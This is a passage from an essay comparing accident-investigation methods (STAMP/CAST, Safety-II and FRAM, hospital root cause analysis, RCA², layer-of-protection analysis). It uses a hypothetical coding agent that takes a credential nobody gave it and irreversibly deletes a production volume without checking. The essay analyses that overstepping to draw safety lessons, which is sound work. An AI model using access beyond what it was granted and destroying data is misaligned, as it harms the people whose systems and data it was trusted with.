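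This result weakens the claim that barrier models are obsolete. A barrier model, used by people who know how to look for organisational causes, produced many of the same findings as STAMP. The study doesn't show whether STAMP's extra time was worth it, because the researchers left out the ninth step, the recommendations. They also worked from a finished report, which had too little history for them to judge whether the railway had drifted towards greater risk.

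Another test is whether analysts agree. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four existing analyses of the capsizing of the South Korean ferry Sewol, which killed 304 people. The two analyses that used STAMP shared 65% of their causal factors, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38%. The overlap between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis was as low as 8%.

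The 8% overlap may partly reflect different descriptions of the same problem rather than contradictory findings. One analyst might write "managers received no report of overloading" where another writes "managers allowed overloading". The percentages are rough because each measure of agreement within a method comes from a single pair of studies. In an earlier conference paper under the same main title, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) reported 61% and 31% for the same comparisons. They also found that each study's recommendations reflected what its analyst knew and cared about.

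A larger test supports STAMP's lead over AcciMap but gives little reason for confidence in either. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2024), 30 expert analysts applied AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet. Analysts agreed with one another significantly more when they used CAST, but all three methods reached only weak to moderate reliability. Analysts can agree and still be wrong, so *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared analyses with an expert reference. The three methods achieved similar, moderate scores, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory.

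All these studies compare analyses with other analyses. To learn whether CAST prevents more accidents than a list of missing controls, researchers would have to follow organisations that acted on the recommendations and count their later accidents.

### Practical objections

The most obvious objection to systemic models is the time and money they require. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, describes systems approaches as "orders of magnitude less expensive", but that claim is about analysis and engineering in general. The Grayrigg comparison suggests that they make investigations take longer, largely because they involve more steps and require more information about the system's structure. A company that investigates a second incident with the same agent could reuse most of the diagram from the first, so later investigations should be faster.

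Training is harder to avoid, because Underwood and Waterson found that the guidance for STAMP contains a lot of jargon and takes considerable reading. The analysts in the 2024 reliability test were experts and still disagreed, and an engineer who writes two post-mortems a year is unlikely to do better. A company should therefore treat CAST's findings as hypotheses and check them where it can, for example by asking the staff whether they knew about the file.

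There is also no obvious place to stop the analysis. Above the company's managers are the developer that trained the model, the storage provider and the regulators, and each has reasons for its decisions. STAMP helps somewhat, because it sets a system's boundary by who is responsible for a given hazard and constraint. In practice, time and access to evidence often determine where the analysis stops. For example, a deployer may be able to establish that the developer gave no warning about credentials, but not why.

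An investigation that reaches so far can also end in recommendations that nobody is responsible for carrying out, such as "the industry should improve its safety culture". Filho and colleagues found that AcciMap studies tended to make recommendations about the whole system, while STAMP studies made a wider range of recommendations at several levels. A control structure makes it easier to assign responsibility because every constraint has a controller that must enforce it. In the example, the storage team would add the production labels and a named manager would approve any removal of a safety measure. The deployer can't order the developer to change the model, but it can request the change and limit the agent's permissions until the developer responds.

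### STAMP and AI systems

Researchers applying STAMP to AI in 2025 used it to look for hazards in advance. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA for systems that contain AI and cites two other 2025 works, by Mylius and by Ayvali, that demonstrate STPA on such systems.

An STPA analyst defines the losses to prevent, models the control structure, identifies control actions that could be unsafe, and works out scenarios in which they might occur. Barrett and colleagues add AI-related prompts for each part of the control loop, including the controller's decision procedure, its process model, the process it controls, and the sensors that supply feedback. They try out the framework on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

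The agent's process model and decision procedure both contributed to the deletion of the volume, and they need separate fixes. The process model was false because it represented the credential as limited to test systems. The decision procedure was inadequate because it allowed an irreversible action without a check. A production label would correct the process model, but it would not stop the agent from deleting an unlabelled volume without checking.

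The framework from Barrett and colleagues covers a simple control system in operation. It leaves out systems with several AI agents and systems that modify themselves, and it doesn't try to address alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Its prompts can help an analyst list ways an agent might take an unsafe action. Finding out which of them explains a particular deletion takes evidence from the incident, and CAST is the method for analyzing incidents. CAST is also still used outside AI. An MIT publications list includes a May 2025 analysis of the conditions sailors face during long ship overhauls.

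The two techniques use the same diagram, so drawing it in advance can help an investigator later. If the company had drawn its control structure before it deployed the agent, the diagram would have shown the prompts as an arrow from the agent to the staff. Anyone updating the diagram after the prompts were gone would have had to erase that arrow a week before the deletion, and could have asked what would replace it.

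## What does resilience engineering look for that the other methods do not?

In a CAST analysis, the 400 harmless clean-ups matter mainly as misleading feedback. Resilience engineers would spend much longer studying how the agent and the staff got the work done each time, because they expect the same habits to explain the deletion.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

The best-known statement of this idea comes from the researcher Erik Hollnagel. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a paper written for hospitals, defines safety in two ways. Under Safety-I, an organisation is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, so investigators look for whatever malfunctioned and repair it or add a barrier against it. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, they pay little attention to the 9,999 times it worked. Safety-II defines safety as having as many things as possible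 go right, so investigators first study how the work usually succeeds.

In the Safety-I view, things go well because people follow the procedure and go wrong because something breaks, so success and failure have different origins. Hollnagel and colleagues think both come from the small adjustments people make all day because time is short or the instructions don't quite fit. These adjustments are usually good enough, but occasionally several combine in a way nobody expected. An action that leads to an accident has therefore probably worked many times before.

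In resilience engineering, "work as imagined" is the idealised version of a task, and "work as done" is what people really do. A doctor who read and applied all fifty pages of a guideline for every headache would have almost no time to treat anyone. In the deleted-volume example, the work as imagined was that a person would consider each of the agent's requests. But 200 prompts a day is about one every two and a half minutes of an eight-hour shift. Staff may well have been approving requests without reading them, in which case the control had largely stopped working before anyone switched it off.

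Hollnagel's method for analysing everyday work is FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method. An analyst lists the functions that the work requires, describes how each one varies, and looks for ways the variations could reinforce each other. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to monitor the variation and damp the harmful combinations. The name refers to resonance in physics, where small, well-timed pushes add up to a large swing.

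In the example, engineers sometimes save time by leaving a credential in a file, the agent sometimes uses access it happens to find, and approvers read some requests more closely than others. A FRAM analyst would treat all of this as ordinary variation and ask how these variations came to coincide. Unlike CAST, FRAM requires the analyst to know how much each function varies on a normal day, which the company can learn only by looking at days when nothing went wrong.

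### Why these authors distrust root causes and hindsight

Cook, a doctor, writes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong." Cook argues that complex systems always contain many flaws and keep running anyway, partly because people work around them. An accident needs several flaws at once, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. The loss of the volume took at least five: the four gaps in the table of missing controls and the agent's unchecked assumption. Cook thinks people single out one flaw because they need something specific to blame.

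This is a good argument against naming a single cause, but it doesn't mean the five factors are equally worth fixing. Cook also warns that remedies tend to make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail, and the prompts may be an example of this.

Hindsight makes it harder to select causes reliably. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, review experiments that began with Fischhoff in 1975. Participants who knew how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than other participants did, even when the experimenters told them to ignore what they knew. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthesiologists read identical descriptions of care with different outcomes. They consistently rated the care substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral.

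A reviewer who knows that the volume held production data will probably judge the staff the same way. The company could test for this by giving engineers from another team the logs of ten clean-ups, each cut off just before the final command, and asking which one ended badly. If they can't tell, it is hard to argue that the staff should have seen the deletion coming.

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, argues that showing what would have prevented an accident doesn't explain why people acted as they did. This objection applies directly to missing-control attribution, including the question "Would it have stopped the loss?" in the table of missing controls. Dekker accepts that such questions help investigators find countermeasures. But to explain the behaviour, investigators need to apply the principle of local rationality and ask why it made sense at the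 time. People can also be unlikely to notice information that is available to them. The credential's permissions were presumably on record, but staff who thought the agent was confined to the test environment had no reason to look them up.

In a field guide for investigators, Dekker (2017) uses the term "bad apple theory" for the opposing view that the system would be fine without a few unreliable people. Dekker also calls the gradual movement towards danger that Rasmussen described "drift into failure".

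*A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook, Woods and Miller, 1998) distinguishes a "first story", in which somebody made an obvious error, from a "second story" about the system's weaknesses and how people had adapted to them. Woods and Cook describe elsewhere how the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because their observations didn't match. The astronomer Bessel later found wide differences between observers in general, because the method made them combine what they saw through a telescope with the sound of a clock, a problem that firing Kinnebrook had not fixed. Similarly, a company that reacts to the deletion by switching to another model may find that the new agent also uses credentials left in files.

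### Interviews about the deleted volume

Dekker recommends that investigators first write down the sequence of events in the language of the people who do the work, and avoid psychological labels such as "lost situation awareness". They then divide the sequence into episodes and, for each one, reconstruct what people could see, what they knew and what they were trying to do. They wait until the end to describe the event in general terms that allow comparison with other accidents.

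For the deleted volume, an interviewer might ask the staff:

- What did you usually do when a prompt appeared, and which ones did you read?
- Did a prompt ever lead you to stop the agent? What had you noticed?
- What else was going on in the week when you switched the prompts off?
- What did the agent do when it lacked the access it needed?
- Did you do anything before starting the agent to make the job safer?
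- How did you know that a clean-up had gone well?

Suppose one engineer had noticed the agent searching through files for credentials and had started moving production credentials out of the way before each run, but was on holiday when the agent deleted the volume. No list of controls would have included her habit, because nobody had designed it and her manager didn't know about it. Cook's claim that people "continuously create safety" refers to work like this. The company could now automate the step so that it doesn't depend on one person remembering.

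The interviews might also show that staff had found some prompts useful. If they had stopped the agent four times in a month, each time because a prompt named an unfamiliar system, the company could restore only the prompts that name unfamiliar systems.

The logs of the 400 clean-ups would show how often the agent used a credential that nobody gave it. Suppose it did so in 60 of them. The behaviour that destroyed the volume would then be a routine part of how the agent finished its work. The company should still forbid it, but the ban would leave about one clean-up in seven unfinished, and staff would soon look for a way around it. Giving the agent a quick way to request access would make the ban more likely to last.

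### Blameless reviews in software

Software companies adopted much of this through the blameless post-mortem, which the engineer John Allspaw promoted at the online marketplace Etsy. A 2013 post on Allspaw's site, Kitchen Soap, starts from the premise that failure is inevitable in complex systems. The Quartz article *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* explains that engineers who have made a mistake describe what they did, what effects they saw, and what they had expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. According to Etsy's *Blameless problem solving*, the company holds post-mortems after incidents whose outcome surprised people. Staff build the timeline together before they draw up recommendations.

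Allspaw and others in the learning-from-incidents community also took up Hollnagel's ideas. *Life comes at you fast*, a post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, presents a recent comment by Allspaw on reliability as a concise description of Safety-II.

It is less clear how much companies have learned. Adrian Hornsby, a former Amazon engineer who now runs a resilience company, argues in Thoughtful Technologist's *The Root Cause of Never Learning* that companies have spent a decade on incident reviews and failure exercises, yet the same incidents keep happening. He is also writing a book on this theme, and the article gives no count of incidents. If he is right, holding blameless meetings isn't enough to keep incidents from recurring.

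Some of the same people have begun to write about AI agents. In the presentation *When AI agents misbehave*, Woods (2025) borrows Hochstein's argument that all modern systems are distributed and layered, so all their challenges are coordination problems. This partly fits the deleted-volume example, where poor communication among staff may have contributed. But the argument is too broad, because better coordination alone would not make the agent check its assumptions.

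Hochstein discusses Boris Tane's proposal to make AI agents the first responders to outages and call in a human only for something "genuinely novel". Hollnagel and colleagues quote Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 objection to this kind of arrangement, that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer couldn't automate. Cook writes that people need regular experience of failure to keep a system within safe limits. Under Tane's proposal, engineers would face the hardest outages with less practice on the easy ones. A company could compensate with drills, but these would take up some of the time it had saved.

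*I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, a post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, warns that people will learn much less when language models write the reports, and that readers will probably use AI to summarise them. This seems plausible, because much of the learning happens when engineers interview colleagues and argue about the timeline. Using a model to draft the report from their notes need not do much harm, but if it replaced the interviews, the report would miss the engineer who had been moving the credentials.

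### Can an investigator learn from success?

Leveson co-edited the 2006 book *Resilience Engineering* with Hollnagel and Woods, but has since criticised Safety-II at length. Leveson argues in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Leveson adds in *Safety-III* (2026) that engineers have long tried to prevent hazards before anyone gets hurt, so a purely reactive Safety-I hardly exists. Leveson also finds "going right" too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its production quota and release more toxic waste on the same day, so increasing what goes right need not reduce what goes wrong.

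Her most serious objection is that success leads to overconfidence. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw and changes in how operators worked led to a massive overdose. The earlier lack of harm showed only that the dangerous conditions hadn't yet occurred together. The 400 clean-ups are weak evidence for the same reason. Even if they were all independent and alike, 400 successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as about one in 130.

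This is a strong objection to counting successes, but Hollnagel and colleagues ask investigators to find out how each success happened, and they warn against confirmation bias. An investigator who read the logs and found 60 uses of stray credentials would have discovered the danger before an accident. Leveson's reply to the general idea of studying successes is that investigators already know why things usually go right. That is true of a car's brakes but less true of an agent whose staff had stopped seeing what it did.

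One of Leveson's own cases also supports Hollnagel here. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had resulted. This type of operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, but nobody had told her. An investigator could understand the omission only by learning how nurses had prepared patients when surgeries went well.

Other critics question how much Safety-II adds. *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It) (2018)* argues that hospitals shouldn't dismiss Safety-I just because people sometimes practise it badly. *The Emperor has no clothes (2022)* questions the scientific basis of the "New View", a broader school that treats human error as a symptom of deeper problems. Hollnagel and colleagues partly agree with the 2018 paper. They regard the two approaches as complementary, and they think that most harmful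 events are fairly simple and that organisations can still handle them in familiar ways.

The larger gap is that the 2015 paper argues from principles and examples, and reports no comparison of patient harm between hospitals that adopted Safety-II and hospitals that did not. It suggests that organisations could demonstrate progress by counting what goes right. This is a poor measure of rare failures. The deletion lowered the agent's success rate only from 100% to 99.75%, and any near misses would have counted as successes. The company would learn more by tracking how often the agent used access that nobody had given it.

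### Which parts assume human workers

The engineers who switched off the prompts may not talk without the protection of a blameless review. An agent has no job to lose, but its account of its actions could be inaccurate for other reasons. Dekker's version of local rationality also assumes that people don't come to work to do a bad job, and investigators would have to establish something comparable about an agent's goals before applying the principle to it. Woods and Cook do, however, extend the limits on knowledge and attention to "real machine" problem-solvers.

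Hollnagel and colleagues distinguish more sharply between machines, which either work or fail, and people, who adapt to conditions the designers didn't foresee. The coding agent is a machine that adapts, so it fits neither description well.

Cook's claim that an identical accident is extremely unlikely may also depend on the workers being human, since people differ from one another and change with experience. But thousands of companies can run agents on the same model, and many of those companies keep credentials in files.

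## What happened when hospitals relied on root cause analysis?

For almost thirty years, American hospitals have had to investigate their worst accidents, usually by root cause analysis (RCA), and researchers have read many hundreds of the reports. The reports give a good idea of how a method works when busy people have to use it on a deadline. RCA also demands more than a list of missing controls, because the team is supposed to find the underlying causes. If RCA still tends to end in reminders and extra training, a software company has little reason to expect better from a quicker method.

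### How RCA became compulsory

Root cause analysis (RCA) began in engineering as a way to find hidden faults in production processes. The petrochemical, nuclear and aviation industries adapted it to investigate accidents, and hospitals took it up in the 1990s, according to *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis*. The main mandate dates from 1997, according to PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a guide funded by the US government's health research agency. Since then, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required an RCA after a "sentinel event", a category of serious harm that includes surgery on the wrong part of the body. Most states came to require RCAs too.

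The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals across the country for US military veterans, opened a National Center for Patient Safety in 1998 and introduced its own RCA system in 2000. *The Veterans Affairs root cause analysis system in action* (2002) compared the new analyses with those done under the previous system, and found that investigators had shifted their focus from human errors towards weaknesses in hospital systems. The comparison did not establish whether the resulting changes worked.

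A thorough RCA can uncover many errors behind a single incident. PSNet describes one that followed a heart procedure on the wrong patient, who had a similar name to the right one. The nurse who had sent the patient without a consent form was an obvious culprit, but the team found 17 errors. For example, the cardiology department's home-made scheduling system identified patients by name instead of record number. A junior neurosurgeon had also suspected the mistake but said nothing because the procedure had reached a delicate stage.

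### The case against it

Most hospital root cause analyses (RCAs) are less impressive. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) describes a routine cataract operation in which a surgeon implanted the wrong lens. Staff noticed quickly and the surgeon replaced it safely. The RCA found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought by an assistant and one by the surgeon, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens for another patient.

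The first investigation had correctly identified the second lens as a cause, but none of these actions kept a second lens out of the room. The team needed a better way to find a remedy for a known cause, and a better causal analysis would not have helped much.

Peerally and colleagues make eight complaints about RCA, some about the method and others about how hospitals use it. One problem with the method is its name, because "root cause" suggests that there is one cause to find, or a few. Popular techniques reinforce this idea. In the "five whys", for example, an investigator keeps asking why until an underlying cause appears, which tends to produce a single chain of events. Investigators found 17 errors in the wrong-patient case, which suggests that a good team can look beyond a single chain.

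Other complaints are about how hospitals carry out the analysis. Other high-risk industries use expert accident investigators, whereas hospitals typically rely on local teams with little training in human factors or interviewing. At the time of the article, these teams had 60 days to finish in the UK and 45 in the US, and they had to keep working with the colleagues they were investigating. Peerally and colleagues think these conditions lead teams to settle on a cause that suits everyone, often one that the hospital can easily fix. Finishing the report can then become the goal, and the report lets the hospital claim that it has done something.

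Hospitals are also bad at telling staff what an investigation found, so people who reported a problem may never hear what came of it. Staff get mixed messages about blame too, because managers promise not to blame anyone while disciplinary panels and courts carry on as before. Peerally and colleagues consider the decision charts that some hospitals use to sort an employee's conduct into acceptable and unacceptable too simple for the messy conditions in which people work. They propose that investigators concentrate on learning and refer cases of neglect or flagrant misconduct to regulators or courts under clear rules.

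Another complaint is that RCA treats each incident alone, in one organisation. A hospital may spend a lot to prevent the repeat of a very rare event and miss a condition that contributes to many others. This is more a habit than a limit of the method, because the VA has combined incidents in its reviews. In *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events*, Mills, Neily and colleagues studied 111 VA reviews covering a total of 4,834 harmful or potentially harmful drug events. Each review looked for causes that many of its events shared.

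The "problem of many hands" is harder to solve. Many people and companies, including suppliers of drugs and equipment, contribute to a hazard, and no single one is responsible for the outcome. However skilled its investigators are, a hospital can't order a supplier to redesign a product, so they tend to assign the responsibility to the hospital and recommend something its staff can do.

The remaining complaint, that RCA leads to weak corrective actions, is the one researchers have studied most. Peerally and colleagues add that hospitals carry out only an estimated 45% to 70% of recommended actions, and that a badly designed action can create new risks. They still call RCA promising and want hospitals to improve it, partly by employing professional investigators and looking for hazards before anyone gets hurt.

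### What one hospital recommended

In *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues reviewed 302 RCAs that a 750-bed teaching hospital had submitted to New York's reporting system between 2001 and 2008. A typical team had six to eight members and met once or twice. It interviewed the people involved, then chose one of four verdicts, which ranged from "standard of care met, no action needed" to a failure attributable to an individual practitioner.

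In 196 of the 302 cases, the team proposed no solutions. Some of these patients had probably suffered complications that nobody could have prevented. But judging care against a standard has the same weakness as using a checklist. If everyone met the standard, the team could close the case without asking whether the standard was good enough.

The other 106 RCAs produced 499 solutions. (The paper's abstract gives 731, but its percentages match the lower number.) Training was the most common, at 20%, followed by changes to a process, at 19.6%. Another 15.2% reinforced an existing policy. After a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, for instance, the investigators called the hospital's counting policy "effective as written" and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings. Changes to the physical environment made up 4.8% of solutions, and changes to computer systems 4.6%.

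The hospital investigated 25 cases in which surgeons had left an object inside a patient, and such cases kept occurring throughout the eight years. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that poor solutions are the reason. They may be right, but there were too few cases to establish it. The hospital had about three cases a year in about 35,000 operations. If a new procedure had halved the rate, the hospital would still have had about a one-in-five chance of seeing three or more cases the next year, and staff would reasonably have concluded that nothing had changed.

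The study covers one hospital. The researchers did not have the details of each case, so they couldn't judge whether training was sometimes the right answer. If a hospital buys a new machine that nobody knows how to use, the staff need training. Training is a much less convincing remedy for forgetting, because a nurse who forgets a step usually knew it already.

### Ranking corrective actions by strength

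In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American charity, published guidance meant to steer investigators towards better solutions. It called the improved process RCA², for "root cause analysis and actions". The guidance includes an action hierarchy, based on earlier VA work, that ranks corrective actions by how little they depend on someone remembering or choosing to behave differently. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each level under the VA's closely related criteria. The last column applies the same idea to the deleted volume.

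| Level | Hospital example | Deleted-volume example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger: the design makes the error difficult or impossible | The electronic record lets only doctors of a certain rank authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call | The storage system refuses any request from the agent to delete production data |
| Intermediate: people get better tools or procedures, but still have to use them well | The hospital reviews its short safety meetings to make sure they have a clear structure | The storage system labels production volumes in its replies |
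| Weaker: people have to remember or try harder | Managers share the lessons with the department concerned | Managers remind staff not to leave credentials in files |

RCA² places double checks and warnings among the weaker actions. In the case of the deleted volume, restoring the approval step would therefore rank well below narrowing the overly powerful credential. The list of missing controls for that incident put the two repairs side by side, as though they were equally good.

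Under RCA², teams should include at least one stronger or intermediate action in each review. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018) graded all 1,137 recommendations from 227 RCAs in Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. They rated only 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. Most of the RCAs (72%) had no strong recommendation, but only 31 of the 227, about one in seven, had nothing but weak ones.

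Bowditch and colleagues found much the same in 300 investigations from three Australian states in 2022 and 2023. Of the classifications they gave to recommendations, 6% were strong, 51% medium and 43% weak. The samples differ too much to establish a decline since the earlier study, but there is no sign of improvement. The medium share may be too high, because the study counted reviewing or improving a policy, the most common type of recommendation, as medium. RCA² ranks a new policy among the weaker actions, alongside training.

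In almost every one of these reports, investigators said they took a systems approach, but 47% of the contributing factors they identified were at the level of people, compared with 19% at the level of the organisation. The 47% overstates how much they blamed staff, since the category includes communication within teams and the patient's own condition. Still, in 32 investigations they found contributing factors only at the level of people, and in 70 they found none.

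RCA can't be the only cause of this, because investigators used it in only 39% of the 300 cases. Most of the rest used other methods designed for hospitals or short-form reviews, and four used AcciMap. Bowditch and colleagues did not compare results between methods, so RCA may have done better or worse than average. They point to problems that would affect almost any method, including a lack of expertise in human factors, reliance on interviews and documents instead of observing the work, and pressure to recommend only changes the health service can make itself. Investigators may also leave out stronger actions because they doubt that managers will fund them.

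### What the ranking rests on

The argument for the hierarchy is that people will keep forgetting things and pressing the wrong button, so a measure that depends on them not doing so will eventually fail. Safety engineers have long preferred to remove a hazard, to put a guard around it if they can't remove it, and to rely on warnings only as a last resort.

There is much less direct evidence from hospitals. Kellogg and colleagues refer to a model of effective solutions that members of their team had built from the judgements of front-line staff and safety experts, but note that no trial had tested RCA or the solutions it produces. *Our first review*, a study of RCA reports in Hong Kong's public hospitals, graded the strength of recommendations but did not measure their results. Studies like these can show that hospitals choose actions that experts consider weak, but not that patients would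 have been safer with actions they rate as stronger.

Mills and colleagues came closer to a test by interviewing patient safety managers at VA hospitals about whether things had got better or worse after 993 actions taken in response to drug events. Among the 560 actions that hospitals had fully carried out and measured, better equipment and computers and changes to bedside care were associated with better ratings, while training was associated with worse ratings.

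These results are in the direction the hierarchy predicts, but the correlations were tiny, at about 0.10 for equipment and −0.12 for training on a scale from −1 to 1. The type of action accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. The managers were also judging their own hospitals' work, and any who had learned that training is a weak action may have rated it accordingly. Unsurprisingly, ratings correlated much more strongly, at 0.46, with whether the hospital had carried out the action at all. This matters when choosing between actions, because equipment and computer changes were the hardest to carry out. An investigator who recommends one should check that somebody will fund it.

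The VA also provides a counterexample. McCarthy and Chase report that a programme to train operating-room staff to communicate as a team was associated with fewer deaths after surgery. The training was sustained and involved whole teams, which made it very different from a reminder at a staff meeting. RCA² makes some room for this by ranking simulation-based training above ordinary training. The hierarchy is a sensible default, but a low rank shouldn't automatically rule an action out.

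### Did patients become safer?

*How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety* (Martín-Delgado, Martínez-García et al., 2020) reviewed 21 studies, published through 2018, of the practical value of root cause analysis (RCA) and its effect on avoidable harm. Only two could establish, to some extent, that RCA had made patients safer. Ten identified the recommendations as RCA's main weakness. The reviewers concluded that RCA is useful for identifying causes but not for putting effective preventive measures in place.

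Many of the 21 studies examined reports or interviewed professionals without measuring harm, so they could not have detected a reduction in it. Their results therefore don't show that RCA fails, but they offer disappointingly little evidence of benefit after two decades of compulsory use.

The VA's record looks better. *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) reviewed ten VA studies of changes that hospitals made because an RCA recommended them. All ten reported improvement. PSNet also cites a 2013 study in which VA facilities that performed fewer than four RCAs had higher rates of adverse events than those that performed more.

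Some of the difference may be real. The VA gives each facility a full-time patient safety manager and requires its director to sign every RCA. In Mills and colleagues' sample, hospitals had fully carried out about three-quarters of the actions, which is above the range Peerally and colleagues report for healthcare generally. The VA also investigates close calls, and a quarter of the sample's 143 single-event analyses concerned events that had harmed no one. McCarthy and Chase say that a scheme to recognise good work led facilities to complete better and more timely RCAs, with stronger actions. If incentives and staffing can improve the results this much, many of the problems elsewhere come from how hospitals carry out RCA.

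However, other factors could explain the ten successes out of ten. The studies were retrospective and used different methods, and a team whose changes failed is less likely to publish. Hospitals also tend to act after a bad spell. If a ward that averages three falls a month has six in March, it will probably have fewer in April even if it does nothing. The 2013 finding may not show cause and effect either, because a well-run hospital may both complete more RCAs and harm fewer patients.

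Managers' own ratings are even more favourable. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on hospital recommendations, includes a study in which local managers rated 277 completed actions. The managers judged that 84% of the actions had made things better or much better, and that none had made things worse. Managers have an obvious interest in giving favourable ratings, and none of the studies in the review had comprehensive data on whether similar incidents happened again.

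Even the VA did not always keep track of its own programme. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that VA hospitals completed 18% fewer RCAs in 2014 than in 2010, while incident reports rose by 7%. The National Center for Patient Safety knew of possible reasons for the fall but had not analysed them, so nobody could tell whether it was a cause for concern. Staff may have been sensibly combining similar incidents, or they may have stopped investigating some of them.

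### CAST and RCA on the same events

If RCA's linear view of causes is a large part of the problem, a systemic method such as CAST should produce better recommendations from the same event. Two studies have made this comparison. In one of them, published in 2018, Canham and colleagues worked with 21 healthcare staff and other stakeholders to reanalyse a medication error that a hospital had already investigated by RCA. They used STAMP, the model behind CAST. The RCA had proposed remedies aimed at individuals, whereas the STAMP analysis led the participants to consider how the system was designed and suggest changes to it.

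In 2020, Leveson and colleagues applied CAST to 30 adverse events in heart surgery at a large medical centre. They traced unsafe decisions to the design of the system in which people worked and found that negligence and incompetence played no significant part. They argued that a typical root cause analysis would have missed much of this.

Both studies favour the systemic method, but neither compares the methods fairly. Specialists in human factors or systems theory carried out the new analyses, while ordinary hospital teams do most RCAs. The first study also had 21 participants, many more than an RCA team usually has. Some of the improvement could have come from the analysts' expertise and the size of the group. A fairer comparison would give two equally skilled teams the same time and assign each a different method.

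RCA seems to be the wrong tool for some events, whoever uses it. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on community mental health services, reports that investigators rarely find a root cause there. Critics consider the method especially unsuitable for suicides, which are infrequent and have complicated causes. It is better suited to cases like a sponge left inside a patient, since staff can count sponges and the sequence of events is fairly short.

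### England tries another approach

England's National Health Service (NHS) has gone furthest in moving away from RCA. Its Serious Incident Framework, published in 2010 and updated in 2015, set national requirements for investigating serious incidents, and RCA became the usual way to meet them. *Closing investigations* notes that the framework's criteria for a serious incident ran to almost two pages and focused on harmful outcomes, such as unexpected or avoidable deaths. *Systems Thinking in Mental Health Patient Safety* cites research that found hospitals used the framework inappropriately, wrote poor reports and learned too little to prevent similar incidents.

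The NHS introduced a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), in August 2022. From autumn 2023 it was mandatory for all NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026) describes its aim as a shift from blaming individuals to understanding the system. PSIRF covers near misses as well as harm. Trusts must still investigate certain events, including some deaths, but have much more freedom to decide which other incidents get a full investigation and which get only a brief review.

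PSIRF addresses several of the faults that Peerally and colleagues identified. A trust no longer has to investigate every serious incident separately, so it can study ten similar falls together and spend more time on each investigation it does begin. This freedom also lets a trust avoid an awkward investigation. Most hospitals lack trained investigators, and new rules don't by themselves supply them.

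Nobody has yet shown that patients are safer under the new approach. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, which compares mental healthcare investigation reports, cites a recent review that found little research linking systems-based investigations in that field to changes that reduced harm. In Australia, investigators said they were using a systems approach but still recommended policy reviews and training more often than anything else. NHS researchers could check for the same problem by grading recommendations from before and after 2023, then tracking which ones trusts carried out and how often the same kinds of harm returned.

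## What do chemical plants and oil rigs show about barriers and deeper causes?

Hospital investigators often lack the training, money and authority to change how a system is designed. Chemical and oil companies usually have more of all three, and their engineers calculate how much protection each barrier gives. Their accidents are therefore a good test of how much barriers can explain.

### Multiplying the barriers

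A common method is layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. Engineers take one scenario, such as an overheated reactor, and estimate how often its initiating event happens, for example a cooling pump stopping. They then list the protective layers between that event and an accident, and estimate how likely each layer is to fail when the plant needs it. Multiplying these numbers gives the expected frequency of the accident:

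accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

If the pump stops once a year and each of three layers fails one time in ten, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or one accident every thousand years. If that is higher than the company will accept, it adds or improves a layer. A table of missing controls only records whether each control was there, whereas LOPA also estimates how much each control reduces the frequency of accidents.

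The multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a maintenance crew that sets up all three layers wrongly. Each layer's failure probability of 0.1 then consists of 0.01 from the shared cause and 0.09 from causes of its own. The chance that all three layers fail together is about

0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.011

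which is some eleven times worse than before. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding similar layers hardly helps. A fourth layer with the same weakness would improve the figure only from 0.0107 to 0.0101. Protecting one of the original three from the shared cause would bring it down to about 0.0018.

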